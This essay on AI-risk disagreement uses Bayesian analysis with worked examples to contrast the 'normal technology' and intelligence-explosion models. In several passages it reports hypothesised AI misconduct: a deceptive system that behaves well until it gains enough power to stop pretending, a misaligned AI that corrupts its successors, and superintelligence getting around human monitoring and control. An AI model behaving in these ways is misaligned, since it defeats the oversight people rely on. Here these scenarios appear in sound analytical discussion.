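# Whether disagreement about AI risk is about priors or about rival hypothesis spaces

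## How evidence is split into priors and likelihoods

Some people who study artificial intelligence put the probability that it will cause a catastrophe for humanity well below 1%, and others put it above 50%. One common explanation is that they are weighing the same possibilities and differ only in how probable they found each one at the start. A rival explanation is that they use different models of how AI affects the world, so a fact that counts as a warning under one model matters little under another. Enough shared evidence should resolve a disagreement about starting probabilities, but a disagreement about models could persist or grow in response to the same evidence.

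Two people could read the same AI news in November 2026 and expect different futures. A mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, has proved the Riemann hypothesis, until then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The research organisation METR has found that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate has been doubling every three to four months since 2024. One reader might conclude that AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, and systems far beyond human ability will follow within a few years. The other might accept all of these facts and still expect slower, more uneven change.

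Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, reviews the same news and agrees with the worried camp about the direction of change, but remains sceptical about its speed and scale. The first reason Williams gives concerns priors, meaning what one should expect before looking at the specific evidence. Williams argues that extraordinary things rarely happen, so a prediction of the fastest transformation in history starts from a low probability. The forum post *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* claims that much of anyone's estimate of the risk is "just their prior".

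Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) defend the view that AI's effects will come through slow deployment. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they discuss why it is hard to find a middle ground between that view and *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, and why people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another. If the two sides differed only in a starting probability, they could easily find a middle ground by choosing a number between their two estimates.

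### Bayes' rule in odds form

A person's hypothesis space is the set of mutually exclusive possibilities to which they assign probabilities, and a partition is one way of dividing those possibilities into hypotheses. The prior is the probability a person gives a hypothesis before taking a stated piece of evidence into account, and the posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. The likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Ordinary English blurs the difference between the likelihood and the posterior. Overnight rain makes a wet pavement very probable, so the likelihood is high, but on a street that cleaners hose down every morning, a wet pavement is weak evidence of rain.

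Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The rule is then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under the hypothesis divided by its probability under the alternative. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, the probability that both hold is P(H) × P(E given H), and the probability that E holds without H is P(not-H) × P(E given not-H). Learning E rules out the cases where E is false, so the new odds on H are the first product divided by the second.

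The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* (2004) gives the example of a blood test for HIV. The test is positive for 99% of infected people and 5% of uninfected people, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 19.8 in favour of infection. For a patient from a group in which one person in ten has the virus, the prior odds are 1 to 9, and a positive result raises them to 2.2 to 1, a 69% probability of infection. For a patient from a group in which one person in a thousand has it, the probability after the same result is only about 2%. The patients' doctors can agree about the test's accuracy and still reach very different conclusions.

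People who attribute a dispute to priors have in mind a case where both sides agree on the likelihoods. Evidence enters Bayes' rule only through the likelihood ratio, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that if a scientific community agrees on the likelihoods, any significant disagreement about posteriors should come from disagreement about priors. Agreement on likelihoods is a reasonable assumption for a blood test, because laboratories can measure the error rates. Nobody has measured the corresponding likelihoods for AI risk, such as how often a doomed civilisation proves the Riemann hypothesis first.

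### A worked example

Suppose a sceptic puts the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 0.12%, and a worried expert puts it at 20%. These are the two groups' final medians in Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, where "existential catastrophe" covers human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptic's odds are about 0.0012 and the expert's are 0.25, which is about 208 times as high.

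Suppose both now learn something they agree is ten times as probable if the catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise. The sceptic's odds rise to 0.012, a probability of 1.2%, and the expert's rise to 2.5, or 71%. Raising the sceptic to 20%, where the expert began, would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 208. The same evidence would raise the expert's odds to 52, a probability of about 98%.

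| Likelihood ratio of the shared evidence | Sceptic | Worried expert | Expert's odds ÷ sceptic's odds | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.012% | 2.4% | 208 | 2.4 |
| 1 (no new evidence) | 0.12% | 20% | 208 | 19.9 |
| 10 | 1.2% | 71% | 208 | 70.2 |
| 208 | 20% | 98% | 208 | 78.1 |
| 10,000 | 92% | 99.96% | 208 | 7.6 |

The factor of 208 never changes, because the rule multiplies both people's odds by the same number. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition, the sceptic starts at −2.92 and the expert at −0.60, and each shared piece of evidence shifts both by the same distance. This parallel movement indicates that the two differ only in their priors.

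The tenfold evidence multiplies both people's odds by ten, but it raises the expert's probability by 51 percentage points and the sceptic's by about one. An onlooker who sees only the percentages might think the sceptic had dismissed the evidence. A difference in priors alone cannot make one person's odds rise while the other's fall or stay the same, unless someone started at a probability of exactly zero or one.

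The size of the gap on a given day is less informative. A prior is a prior only relative to the next piece of evidence, and both the 0.12% and the 20% already reflect years of reading. The factor of 208 between their odds could be left over from different starting points, or it could just as easily have built up because the two people attached different likelihood ratios to the same reports. Their reactions to new evidence can distinguish these explanations.

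Even with shared likelihoods, the sceptic and the expert will expect to see different evidence. A coherent reasoner's current probability equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, which limits how likely they can think a large change of mind is. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that someone at 1% on AI doom should think it less than 10% likely that they will ever be at 10%. Likewise, the sceptic at 0.12% should give at most a 0.6% chance to ever reaching 20%. The expert would find a single report with a likelihood ratio of 208 about 34 times as probable as the sceptic would, only because the expert gives more weight to the futures that tend to produce such reports. An event that surprises one side and not the other therefore doesn't by itself prove that they hold different models.

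### How priors wash out

Bayesians expect differences in priors to "wash out" as evidence accumulates, and this can happen even if the factor between two people's odds never changes. Strong enough evidence brings both probabilities close to 100%, so in the last row of the table, a 208-fold difference in odds is a difference of only a few percentage points in probability.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a coin that lands heads 72 times in 100 tosses. That result is almost 18,000 times as probable if the coin has a three-in-four chance of landing heads as it is if the coin is fair. A person who first thought fairness 100 times as plausible as the bias will now think the bias about 178 times as plausible as fairness.

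*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) summarizes a 1954 claim by the statistician Leonard Savage that a Bayesian who gives the truth a nonzero probability will eventually learn it, as long as the observations are informative. Two people who see the same observations should therefore end up agreeing, however far apart they began.

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that if two agents with different priors watch the same sequence of events and agree on which events are possible, their opinions about the rest of the sequence will converge (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996, *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*). QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* gives the exact version. If the first agent assigns positive probability to every event that the second does, the second is certain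 that the largest difference between their probabilities for future events will shrink to zero. If the condition holds in both directions, both agents are certain of this.

These results concern the long run, which may not be available here because the twenty-first century can't be repeated like a coin toss. Reaching the last row of the table would take more than thirteen independent findings, each twice as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. A difference in priors alone could therefore explain a disagreement that has lasted for years. Even in the long run, Blackwell and Dubins's theorem covers only the merging of forecasts about further observations. Acemoglu and colleagues show that people who are unsure how observations relate to the underlying facts can disagree about those facts even after unlimited data.

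### Aumann's agreement theorem

Washing out takes a long run of shared evidence, but people can also reach agreement without sharing their evidence. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, the game theorist Robert Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Common knowledge means that both know the posteriors, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. Knowing each other's posteriors is not enough, as Aumann shows with an example of four possible states in which each person knows the other's posterior, but one posterior is 1/2 and the other is 1/3.

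In the proof, each person's information divides the possible states of the world into cells. A person knows which cell contains the true state, but not which state in that cell is true. If the two people's posteriors for an event are common knowledge, there is a set of states throughout which the first person's posterior is q1 and the second's is q2. This set is made up of whole cells for each person. Since the event has probability q1 in each of the first person's cells in the set, it has probability q1 in the whole set. By the same reasoning, it has probability q2 in the whole set. Both probabilities use the same set and the same prior, so q1 equals q2.

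Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias, in which both people start by treating every bias as equally probable. Each privately tosses the coin once, and one gets heads and the other tails. Their probabilities for heads on the next toss are then 2/3 and 1/3. Once they announce these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, they may have to announce revised numbers more than once, but their numbers will eventually match.

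Aaronson shows in *The Complexity of Agreement* that two people with a common prior can very probably come within a margin ε of each other by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much each of them knows. He had first conjectured that such a conversation would take far too long, which could have explained why people disagree in practice. His result brings us back to the common prior, and to where differences in priors could come from.

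Aumann also had doubts on this point. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that rational people with exactly the same information have no basis for different probabilities. Aumann observed that people who respect each other's opinions "disagree heartily", which might count against Harsanyi's view, but he added that they may suspect each other of systematic biases in reasoning.

Aumann's theorem supports the priors explanation of the AI dispute less than it may seem to, because it uses "prior" in a wider sense. Aumann's prior is a probability distribution over complete states of the world, including how each person gets information. It therefore fixes the likelihoods as well as the starting probability of each hypothesis. Aaronson remarks that people who share such a prior would even agree on the probabilities of different readings of an ambiguous sentence. Two honest people who talk at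 length and still disagree may lack a common prior in Aumann's sense even if they give "catastrophe by 2100" the same starting probability and disagree only about what the evidence indicates.

### Three assumptions behind the split

Calling the 208-fold gap a difference in priors, in the narrow sense of the worked example, assumes that the sceptic and the expert use the same partition, that they assign the same likelihoods to the hypotheses in it, and that one of those hypotheses is true.

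Two people can answer the same question without sharing a partition. "Existential catastrophe caused by AI" covers many different courses of events, and one person may sort them by how fast AI improves while another sorts them by how institutions adopt it. The 208 then correctly measures how far apart their answers are but doesn't show where the difference arises. To find out, they would need a finer list of hypotheses to which both could assign probabilities.

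If two people assign different likelihoods, the same evidence can move them in opposite directions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical science in which one researcher thinks a result is very probable under one theory and very improbable under its rival, while a colleague thinks the reverse. Each then counts the result as strong support for a different theory. They have to agree on what the theories predict before further results can bring their views together.

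The list of hypotheses may also leave out what is going to happen, and Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 1966 theorem by Berk showing that when people give no probability to the process that generates their data, their posteriors may never settle. Two people who overlook the same possibility might also converge on the same wrong answer and take their agreement as confirmation. People can reserve some probability for a catch-all hypothesis, "none of those listed", but it has no definite likelihood, so two people who agree about every explicit hypothesis can still differ over how well the evidence fits the catch-all. When someone formulates a new hypothesis, its prior comes out of the catch-all's probability.

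## The two models of AI: normal technology and intelligence explosion

Two publications from April 2025 give rival accounts of how AI will change the world. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, focuses on the speed of AI progress. It describes AI systems that speed up AI research until they create a superintelligence, a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published two weeks later by the Knight First Amendment Institute, focuses on how institutions adopt AI and compares it to electricity and the internet. Each account contains a model, meaning a choice of variables and a description of how they cause one another and produce the evidence people see.

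### From a new method to a changed society

In Narayanan and Kapoor's model, an improvement in AI affects society only after passing through four stages, and something slows it at each one. Narayanan's World Bank presentation *AI as Normal Technology*, which shares the essay's title, lists these stages as methods, products, early adoption and adaptation.

Methods are what AI models can do, such as a large language model's ability to write code, and researchers measure them with benchmarks. Progress slows at this stage when researchers concentrate on popular ideas, as they did when the field neglected neural networks for decades. The number of AI papers has been taking less than two years to double, but the Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites an analysis of 241 subjects that found it was harder for new ideas to break through in fields that published more.

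Products are applications that people can use, such as a code editor with AI built in. A model that does well on a test may still fail too often to be useful, and developers may need real-world experience to fix those failures. Self-driving cars improved through a loop: better software let them drive in more conditions, and that driving supplied data for better software. The game-playing program AlphaZero completed a similar loop in a few hours by playing against itself, but the cars took more than two decades because safety limited how much each version could drive.

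During early adoption, people learn when to use a product and when to distrust it. An August 2024 survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, almost a year after "thinking" models arrived in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. Both figures predate the models of 2026, so they illustrate this learning process better than they measure adoption today. Where mistakes can do serious harm, safety concerns slow adoption further. The health software company Epic made a sepsis prediction tool that did well in internal tests but then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

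Adaptation takes longest because organisations, laws and norms have to change. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station opened, electricity did little for measured productivity. Factory owners gained much from it only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

The later stages also affect the earlier ones, since developers improve products by watching people use them. The model therefore has its own feedback loop, but the loop moves only as fast as customers and institutions do. Narayanan and Kapoor think impacts would be slow even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. They write in their September 2025 guide to the essay that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, so AI cannot overcome them by improving its own design. An AI that invented better drugs, for example,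 would still have to wait for patients to complete a trial.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, though the word "normal" can suggest that they expect AI to stay weak. The forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* discusses an interview in which Narayanan describes a fairly near future where chief executives could hand most or all of their big decisions to AI. The poster wonders how anyone could call that normal. Both models allow for very capable AI, so a forecast of capabilities alone does not show which model a person holds.

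### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes the feared route to catastrophe as two steps. As AI systems become more capable, they gain power, meaning the ability to change their environment, and that power leads to humans losing control. People who expect superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep very capable systems from gaining power, so they put their hopes in alignment, which means getting AI systems to want what people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that alignment will be enough, and would rather stop capability from turning into power.

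Narayanan and Kapoor would control AI with methods engineers already use on other systems. An organisation can audit an AI system before deployment, monitor it afterwards, give it access only to what it needs for a task, and install circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a threshold. None of these methods requires the system to have good goals. They say that controlling AI this way "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

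Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to test AI on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones, so a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would never be put in charge of a factory. A deceptive system might behave well until it has enough power to stop pretending, but they regard deception as an engineering problem and think better AI will also help to detect it.

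Companies would have to want this control, and the essay's evidence that they would is mixed. In self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence. But social media companies competed to make their feeds more engaging, and regulators were slow to respond. The essay also leaves out military AI, where competition might put the most pressure on safety.

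Catastrophe can still occur in this model, but it would come from people misusing AI or deploying it carelessly. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether its true probability is zero. They worry more about inequality, the concentration of power and the erosion of democracy.

### The loop in which AI does AI research

The rival model is much older. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine that surpassed humans at all intellectual activities "could design even better machines", because designing machines is one of those activities. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this can repeat, with each system building a more capable successor. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement, and an intelligence explosion is the rapid growth in capability that it might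 cause.

In *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates most of its own research and makes algorithmic progress ten times as fast as it otherwise would. It then creates a superhuman AI researcher, and a misaligned superintelligence exists by the end of 2027. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, named the scenario's emphasis on self-improvement as one of the main things it got right.

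Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, supply the numbers behind the scenario. They estimate how long humans alone would need to get from each milestone to the next with no increase in the computing power used for training. They then estimate a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster the research goes with AI.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Median time to the next milestone, humans only | Median time to the next milestone, with AI |
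|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years, or none (15% chance) | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 0.16 years |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | | |

Getting from the superhuman researcher to the superintelligent one would take 19 years of work at human speed, nine months at 25 times that speed, and four weeks at 250 times. The multiplier climbs from 25 to 250 along the way, and the simulation's median is a little under four months. Overall, more than a century of human research would take about a year.

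This model has bottlenecks too, but they are inside the AI company. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that superhuman coders would write code about 100 times as fast as people but speed up research only fivefold, because someone still has to choose the experiments and wait for them to run. Several of their other inputs are equally rough. For the superhuman researcher, one method gave a multiplier of 417, which they rejected as too high. They instead used two methods that gave about 25, one of which relied partly on a survey of eight people. Their 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100, and in December 2025 they added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuition.

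The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replaced these calculations that month with its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did, but still centred on the loop.

### The growth equation

A simple equation shows what the loop needs in order to explode. Let A stand for AI capability and suppose that

dA/dt = A^k

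The left side is the rate at which capability grows, and k measures how strongly that rate depends on AI's current capability. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−k) times as long as the previous one. The table starts from A = 1.

| k | Capability at time t | Time taken by the first three doublings | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 0.83, 1.17, 1.66 | Each doubling takes longer |
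| 1 | e^t | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 | Exponential |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | Infinite at t = 1 |

If k is below 1, AI still helps to improve AI, but the difficulty of further improvements grows faster than AI's ability to make them. If k equals 1, the two effects balance and growth is exponential. If k is above 1, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

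Economists derive k from a model of research in which progress is proportional to L^λ × A^(1−β). L is the amount of research labour, A is the efficiency of the software, λ measures how much adding labour speeds up progress, and β measures how fast new ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, L is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient provides twice as many researchers. Substituting A for L gives k = 1 + λ − β. An explosion requires k to be larger than 1, so λ must be larger than β.

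Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, take central estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β from earlier work, which makes k 1.39. Each doubling would then take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, all the rest would follow within 19 months of the start. Li and colleagues offer these numbers as an illustration, not as a forecast of a date. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites research that found the returns to software research may be high enough for this kind of growth, though the evidence is not conclusive.

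The estimate of λ may be too high. Ord caps λ at 1, arguing that twice as many researchers working at once will duplicate some of each other's work. With λ at 1 and β still at 1.01, k would be 0.99, just too low for an explosion. This doesn't refute the estimate, since a lower λ might go with a lower β in the same data, but it shows that the case for an explosion depends heavily on quantities that are hard to measure.

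No physical process reaches infinity, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects AI to. The equation also assumes that every improvement feeds back instantly, but a new system takes time to design and train. Ord calls the time taken by each round of the feedback loop the generation time. If this time cannot fall below some minimum, capability cannot become infinite in finite time, however large the gains from each round. Li and colleagues likewise prove that any fixed deployment delay prevents an infinite explosion in their delayed-feedback models.

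These models allow extremely fast growth even with a delay, though a delay might seem to support the normal technology view. With a fixed delay and λ above β, capability grows doubly exponentially, meaning that its growth rate also rises exponentially. The length of the delay then matters a great deal, as does which delay applies. An AI company can train a successor before hospitals or factories have adopted the current system, so the slow stages in Narayanan and Kapoor's model may never enter the feedback loop.

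### Why speed and misaligned goals are dangerous together

In the intelligence explosion model, the danger comes from the combination of fast progress and badly chosen goals. Fast progress would not have to end in catastrophe if the resulting systems shared people's goals. Badly chosen goals might be survivable if AI improved slowly, because people could find and correct the fault in a weak system before building a stronger one.

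Ord gives several reasons why self-improvement could turn a correctable fault into a disaster. Capabilities might outpace both safety research and society's ability to respond. Larger jumps between releases would remove the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. A single misaligned AI that helped build its successors could deliberately corrupt all of them. A lead of a few months could become decisive, which would encourage a race.

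AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) follows the same structure. It covers how fast AI might move from superhuman coding to superintelligence, and separately covers what AI will want and whether AI systems will be able to align their successors.

In the intelligence explosion model, a catastrophe can begin inside an AI company before the public has used the system that causes it. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, so their safeguards mostly apply at that later stage.

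### What the authors think they disagree about

Narayanan and Kapoor describe their dispute with *AI 2027* as one between "very different causal understandings of how technology will impact society". They consider their causal account the core of their thesis and say that anyone who shares it already holds the normal technology view. The thesis therefore seems "almost tautological" to many readers. They add that contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them. A worldview here is a model together with a vocabulary, standards of evidence and possibly values.

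One exchange shows how the bundling hinders debate. The *AI 2027* team often asks Narayanan and Kapoor what the world will look like in 2027, and they reply that it will look much as it did in 2025. The team then asks about 2035 or 2045 and sees the lack of a concrete scenario as a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such scenarios are meaningful only within the team's worldview, because in the normal-technology view the outcome depends on choices people have yet to make.

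Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that there is no stable position between the two models, because mixing parts of two causal accounts risks inconsistency. For example, averaging a one-year takeoff with a thirty-year rollout gives about fifteen years, which neither mechanism would produce. For the same reason, they think that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly wrong.

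Their own guide gives a reason to doubt that the claims are so closely tied. It says that the case for slow economic change and the case for easy control rest on largely different arguments, so a reader can coherently accept one and reject the other. Someone could take a kind of middle position, expecting hospitals and factories to take decades to adopt AI but still fearing what happens inside AI companies next year. The two camps were already working on a joint statement of their agreements when the guide came out.

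### Is self-improvement a crux?

Alexander replied to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which calls the biggest disagreement "paradigmatic". He and his colleagues expect AI to enter a self-improvement loop within two to ten years and become capable enough to make Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about its limits irrelevant. They see self-improvement as the key point of disagreement and think the two treat it as a side issue.

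The reply also disputes the speed limits one by one. Alexander argues that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, and that the ones who matter most are AI companies, governments and the military. AI companies are skilled users of AI and face little regulation. He accepts that self-driving cars took decades to learn, but points out that a teenager can learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. The cars' slowness may reflect how inefficiently current AI learns from data, which could improve. He also agrees that progress will be gradual in the sense of having no sudden jumps, but argues that it can still be steep, like the face of Mount Everest.

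The AI Futures Project reply accepts that monitoring and similar control methods are valuable while AI is close to human level. Alexander thinks they would protect people from a superintelligence about as well as a good password protects someone from a national intelligence service that wants to kill them. He grants that control might work indefinitely if AI remained "minimally-intelligent and unagentic", which he takes to be the essay's scenario. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep rising and rely on people to withhold power from capable systems, so Alexander is answering a claim about limited capabilities that they don't make.

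A crux is a question whose answer a person expects to change their estimate of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement is a crux for Alexander but not for them. They think AI researchers are nowhere near achieving it, and that even if they did, it would not lead to superintelligence, because better technical design cannot remove the external bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI. They say much of the rest of the exchange, including a dispute over whether AI can be far better than people at forecasting and persuasion, also fails to address their position.

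The two sides disagree about whether AI's capabilities can affect the limits institutions place on it. In Narayanan and Kapoor's model, these limits affect what AI can do, but a more capable AI cannot remove them. In Alexander's model, AI companies also use superintelligence to overcome bottlenecks, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. If this is possible, self-improvement weakens every later limit, and it would be strange not to treat it as a crux. Otherwise, faster research only adds to the inventions waiting for society to adopt them.

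Writers in 2026 were still arguing over this arrow. Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) criticises writers who treat artificial general intelligence as a kind of universal solvent for human institutions. On the other side is the 2026 essay *AI is not normal technology*. A commenter complained that it seemed to repeat Alexander's reply, and its writer, who had not read the reply beforehand, agreed that they had "tons of overlap". Since the two reached the same objections separately, they probably found a real point of conflict between the models.

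Narayanan and Kapoor say that recursive self-improvement is "not a crux", but in a footnote to the guide they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves it. By the definition above, that makes self-improvement at least a minor crux for them. The two statements can be reconciled. Their model implies that self-improvement would leave the external limits in place, but seeing it happen would still give them a reason to trust the model less.

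The table shows which variables the two models share. Some have different names in each model, so each side can easily think the other has ignored something.

| Where it appears | Variable | Role in normal technology | Role in intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | AI capability | Starts the chain and may rise indefinitely | Both the product of AI research and its main input |
| Both | AI systems' goals | A possible fault for testing and monitoring to catch | A cause of catastrophe when progress is fast |
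| Both | Control methods | The main defence | A way to buy time while AI is near human level |
| Both, under different names | Delay in each round of improvement | "Speed limits", mostly outside AI companies | "Generation time" and research bottlenecks, mostly inside them |
| Both, under different names | Ability to change the world | "Power", which people can withhold | "Superintelligence", which can get around people |
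| Normal technology only | Pace of change in organisations, laws and norms | Makes impacts take decades | Not part of the takeoff calculation |
| Intelligence explosion only | Returns to AI research (k) | Not needed for the argument | Determines whether progress accelerates |

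## Why the likelihood of a broad hypothesis contains a hidden prior

Arguments about AI risk are often about broad claims such as "AI is dangerous". That claim could be true in the intelligence explosion model because of badly chosen goals, or in the normal technology model because of misuse or careless deployment. It is therefore a composite hypothesis, meaning that it covers several specific hypotheses, each with its own likelihood. To say how probable a piece of evidence would be if AI were dangerous, a person has to assign a prior probability to each kind of danger, so the likelihood of the broad claim depends partly on that person's priors.

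### A weighted average

Suppose that H covers the specific hypotheses h1, h2 and so on, and that exactly one of these is true if H is true. The evidence E can then occur together with H only by occurring together with one of them, so

P(E and H) = P(E given h1) × P(h1) + P(E given h2) × P(h2) + …

Dividing both sides by P(H) turns the left side into P(E given H). On the right it turns each P(h_i) into P(h_i given H), the probability that h_i is the true version of H if H is true at all. With a vertical bar for "given" and Σ for a sum over the specific hypotheses, the result is

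P(E|H) = Σ P(E|h_i) × P(h_i|H)

The likelihood of a broad hypothesis H is a weighted average of the likelihoods of the specific hypotheses h_i that it contains. The weights, P(h_i|H), are priors over those hypotheses, because a person holds them before seeing the evidence.

The HIV test's 99% detection rate is an average too, because infected people differ. The weights in that average come from the sample of infected people a laboratory tests, but nobody can sample dangerous futures.

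In *Challenges to Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, Norton calls the likelihood of a broad hypothesis a "compound quantity". His example is choosing between a straight line and a more complicated curve to fit 18 noisy data points. "The relationship is a straight line" covers infinitely many lines, so its likelihood depends on how much weight a person gives to each slope and intercept. They cannot all get equal weight, because equal weights over an unlimited range cannot add up to one.

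### Ann and Bob

Ann and Bob learn that an AI agent misbehaved in a test. They consider the same four scenarios for how AI will turn out, and they agree on how probable the misbehaviour would be under each. The numbers are invented.

| Story | Group | Likelihood of the misbehaviour | Ann's weight within the group | Bob's weight within the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents pursue their own goals | Dangerous | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
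| Harm comes through misuse | Dangerous | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Capable but controllable | Safe | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Little effect in practice | Safe | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

For Ann, the likelihood under "dangerous" is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and under "safe" it is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.13. Her likelihood ratio is about 5.7. For Bob, the same calculation gives 0.26 and 0.37, a ratio of about 0.7. If both start at 50%, Ann's probability that AI is dangerous rises to 85% and Bob's falls to 41%.

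Bob's reasoning is sound. He thinks that if AI turns out to be dangerous, it will mostly be because bad people use obedient systems, which seldom misbehave in tests. The safe futures he expects mostly involve powerful agents that need supervision, and those agents misbehave fairly often. The test result therefore makes him think AI is more likely to be powerful and supervised. It also raises his probability that agents will pursue their own goals from 5% to 13%, so he is more worried about that danger but less worried overall.

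With these four likelihoods, the ratio must lie between 0.5 (0.2/0.4) and 8 (0.8/0.1), whatever the weights. The odds can rise or fall depending on the weights unless every likelihood on one side is higher than every likelihood on the other. The statistician Richard Royall had pointed out this general rule, and Zhang (2009) discusses it in *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses*. Here the ranges overlap, since the dangerous stories run from 0.2 to 0.8 and the safe ones from 0.1 to 0.4. To be sure of moving Ann and Bob in the same direction, the evidence would have to be more probable under both misuse and runaway goals than under controllable AI.

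Zhang prefers to drop the weights and judge each broad hypothesis by its best-fitting member. That gives 0.8 against 0.4, so everyone gets a ratio of 2 in favour of danger. Zhang argues that weights bring in outside opinions, while the best fit depends only on the evidence. But far-fetched stories then count in full. Someone could add to "safe" a story in which AI is harmless and testers rig every test to produce misbehaviour. Its likelihood is 1, so the same result would now slightly favour safety. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is easy to invent hypotheses that make any evidence certain, and that only prior probabilities can limit their influence. A weighted average does this by giving the rigged-test story almost no weight.

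### What happens when the evidence repeats

Suppose that agents go on misbehaving in further tests, and that the results are independent of one another under each story.

| Misbehaviours so far | Ann's probability of "dangerous" | Bob's probability of "dangerous" | Ann's odds ÷ Bob's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 85% | 41% | 8 |
| 2 | 96% | 41% | 34 |
| 3 | 98% | 50% | 62 |
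| 4 | 99% | 65% | 76 |
| 10 | 99.99% | 99% | 81 |

Bob's updates change direction at the third result because each misbehaviour affects his view of what a dangerous future would look like, as well as whether one is coming. After two misbehaviours, his weight on "agents pursue their own goals" within "dangerous" rises from 10% to 64%, so the likelihood he gives another misbehaviour under "dangerous" rises from 0.26 to 0.58.

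In the long run, only the best-fitting story on each side matters, and each new result doubles both Ann's and Bob's odds. Ann's odds stay 81 times as high as Bob's because she started out thinking "own goals" nine times as probable as "controllable", while he thought the reverse. Their disagreement would look like one about likelihoods to an observer who met them at the first test, but like one about priors to someone who met them at the tenth.

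Ann and Bob converge because the four stories have different likelihoods, so enough results can distinguish them. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) shows what can happen when the likelihoods are the same. Two people are unsure whether the best policy is liberal or conservative, both on the economy and on immigration. The first gives "liberal" a probability of 5/8 on each question, and the second gives it 3/8. Both then learn that the two questions have the same answer, but not which answer it is. The first person's probability for "liberal" rises to 3/4 on both questions, and the second's falls to 1/4. More evidence of this kind will never bring them together, because it is equally probable whether both answers are liberal or both are conservative.

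Something similar could happen with AI if people learned that fast progress and catastrophe go together, as do slow progress and safety, but not which pair to expect. People who already leaned towards either pair would become more confident in both parts of it.

Even so, each of Danenberg's two people doubles the probability that both answers are liberal and the probability that both are conservative. Danenberg proves that people who share a finite list of states and a likelihood for each can move apart on every separate question, but not by a stricter measure that also includes combinations of answers.

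### The same problem in statistics

Statisticians often compare two models with a Bayes factor, which is the ratio of the models' average likelihoods. Each average is weighted by the model's own prior over its unknown quantities.

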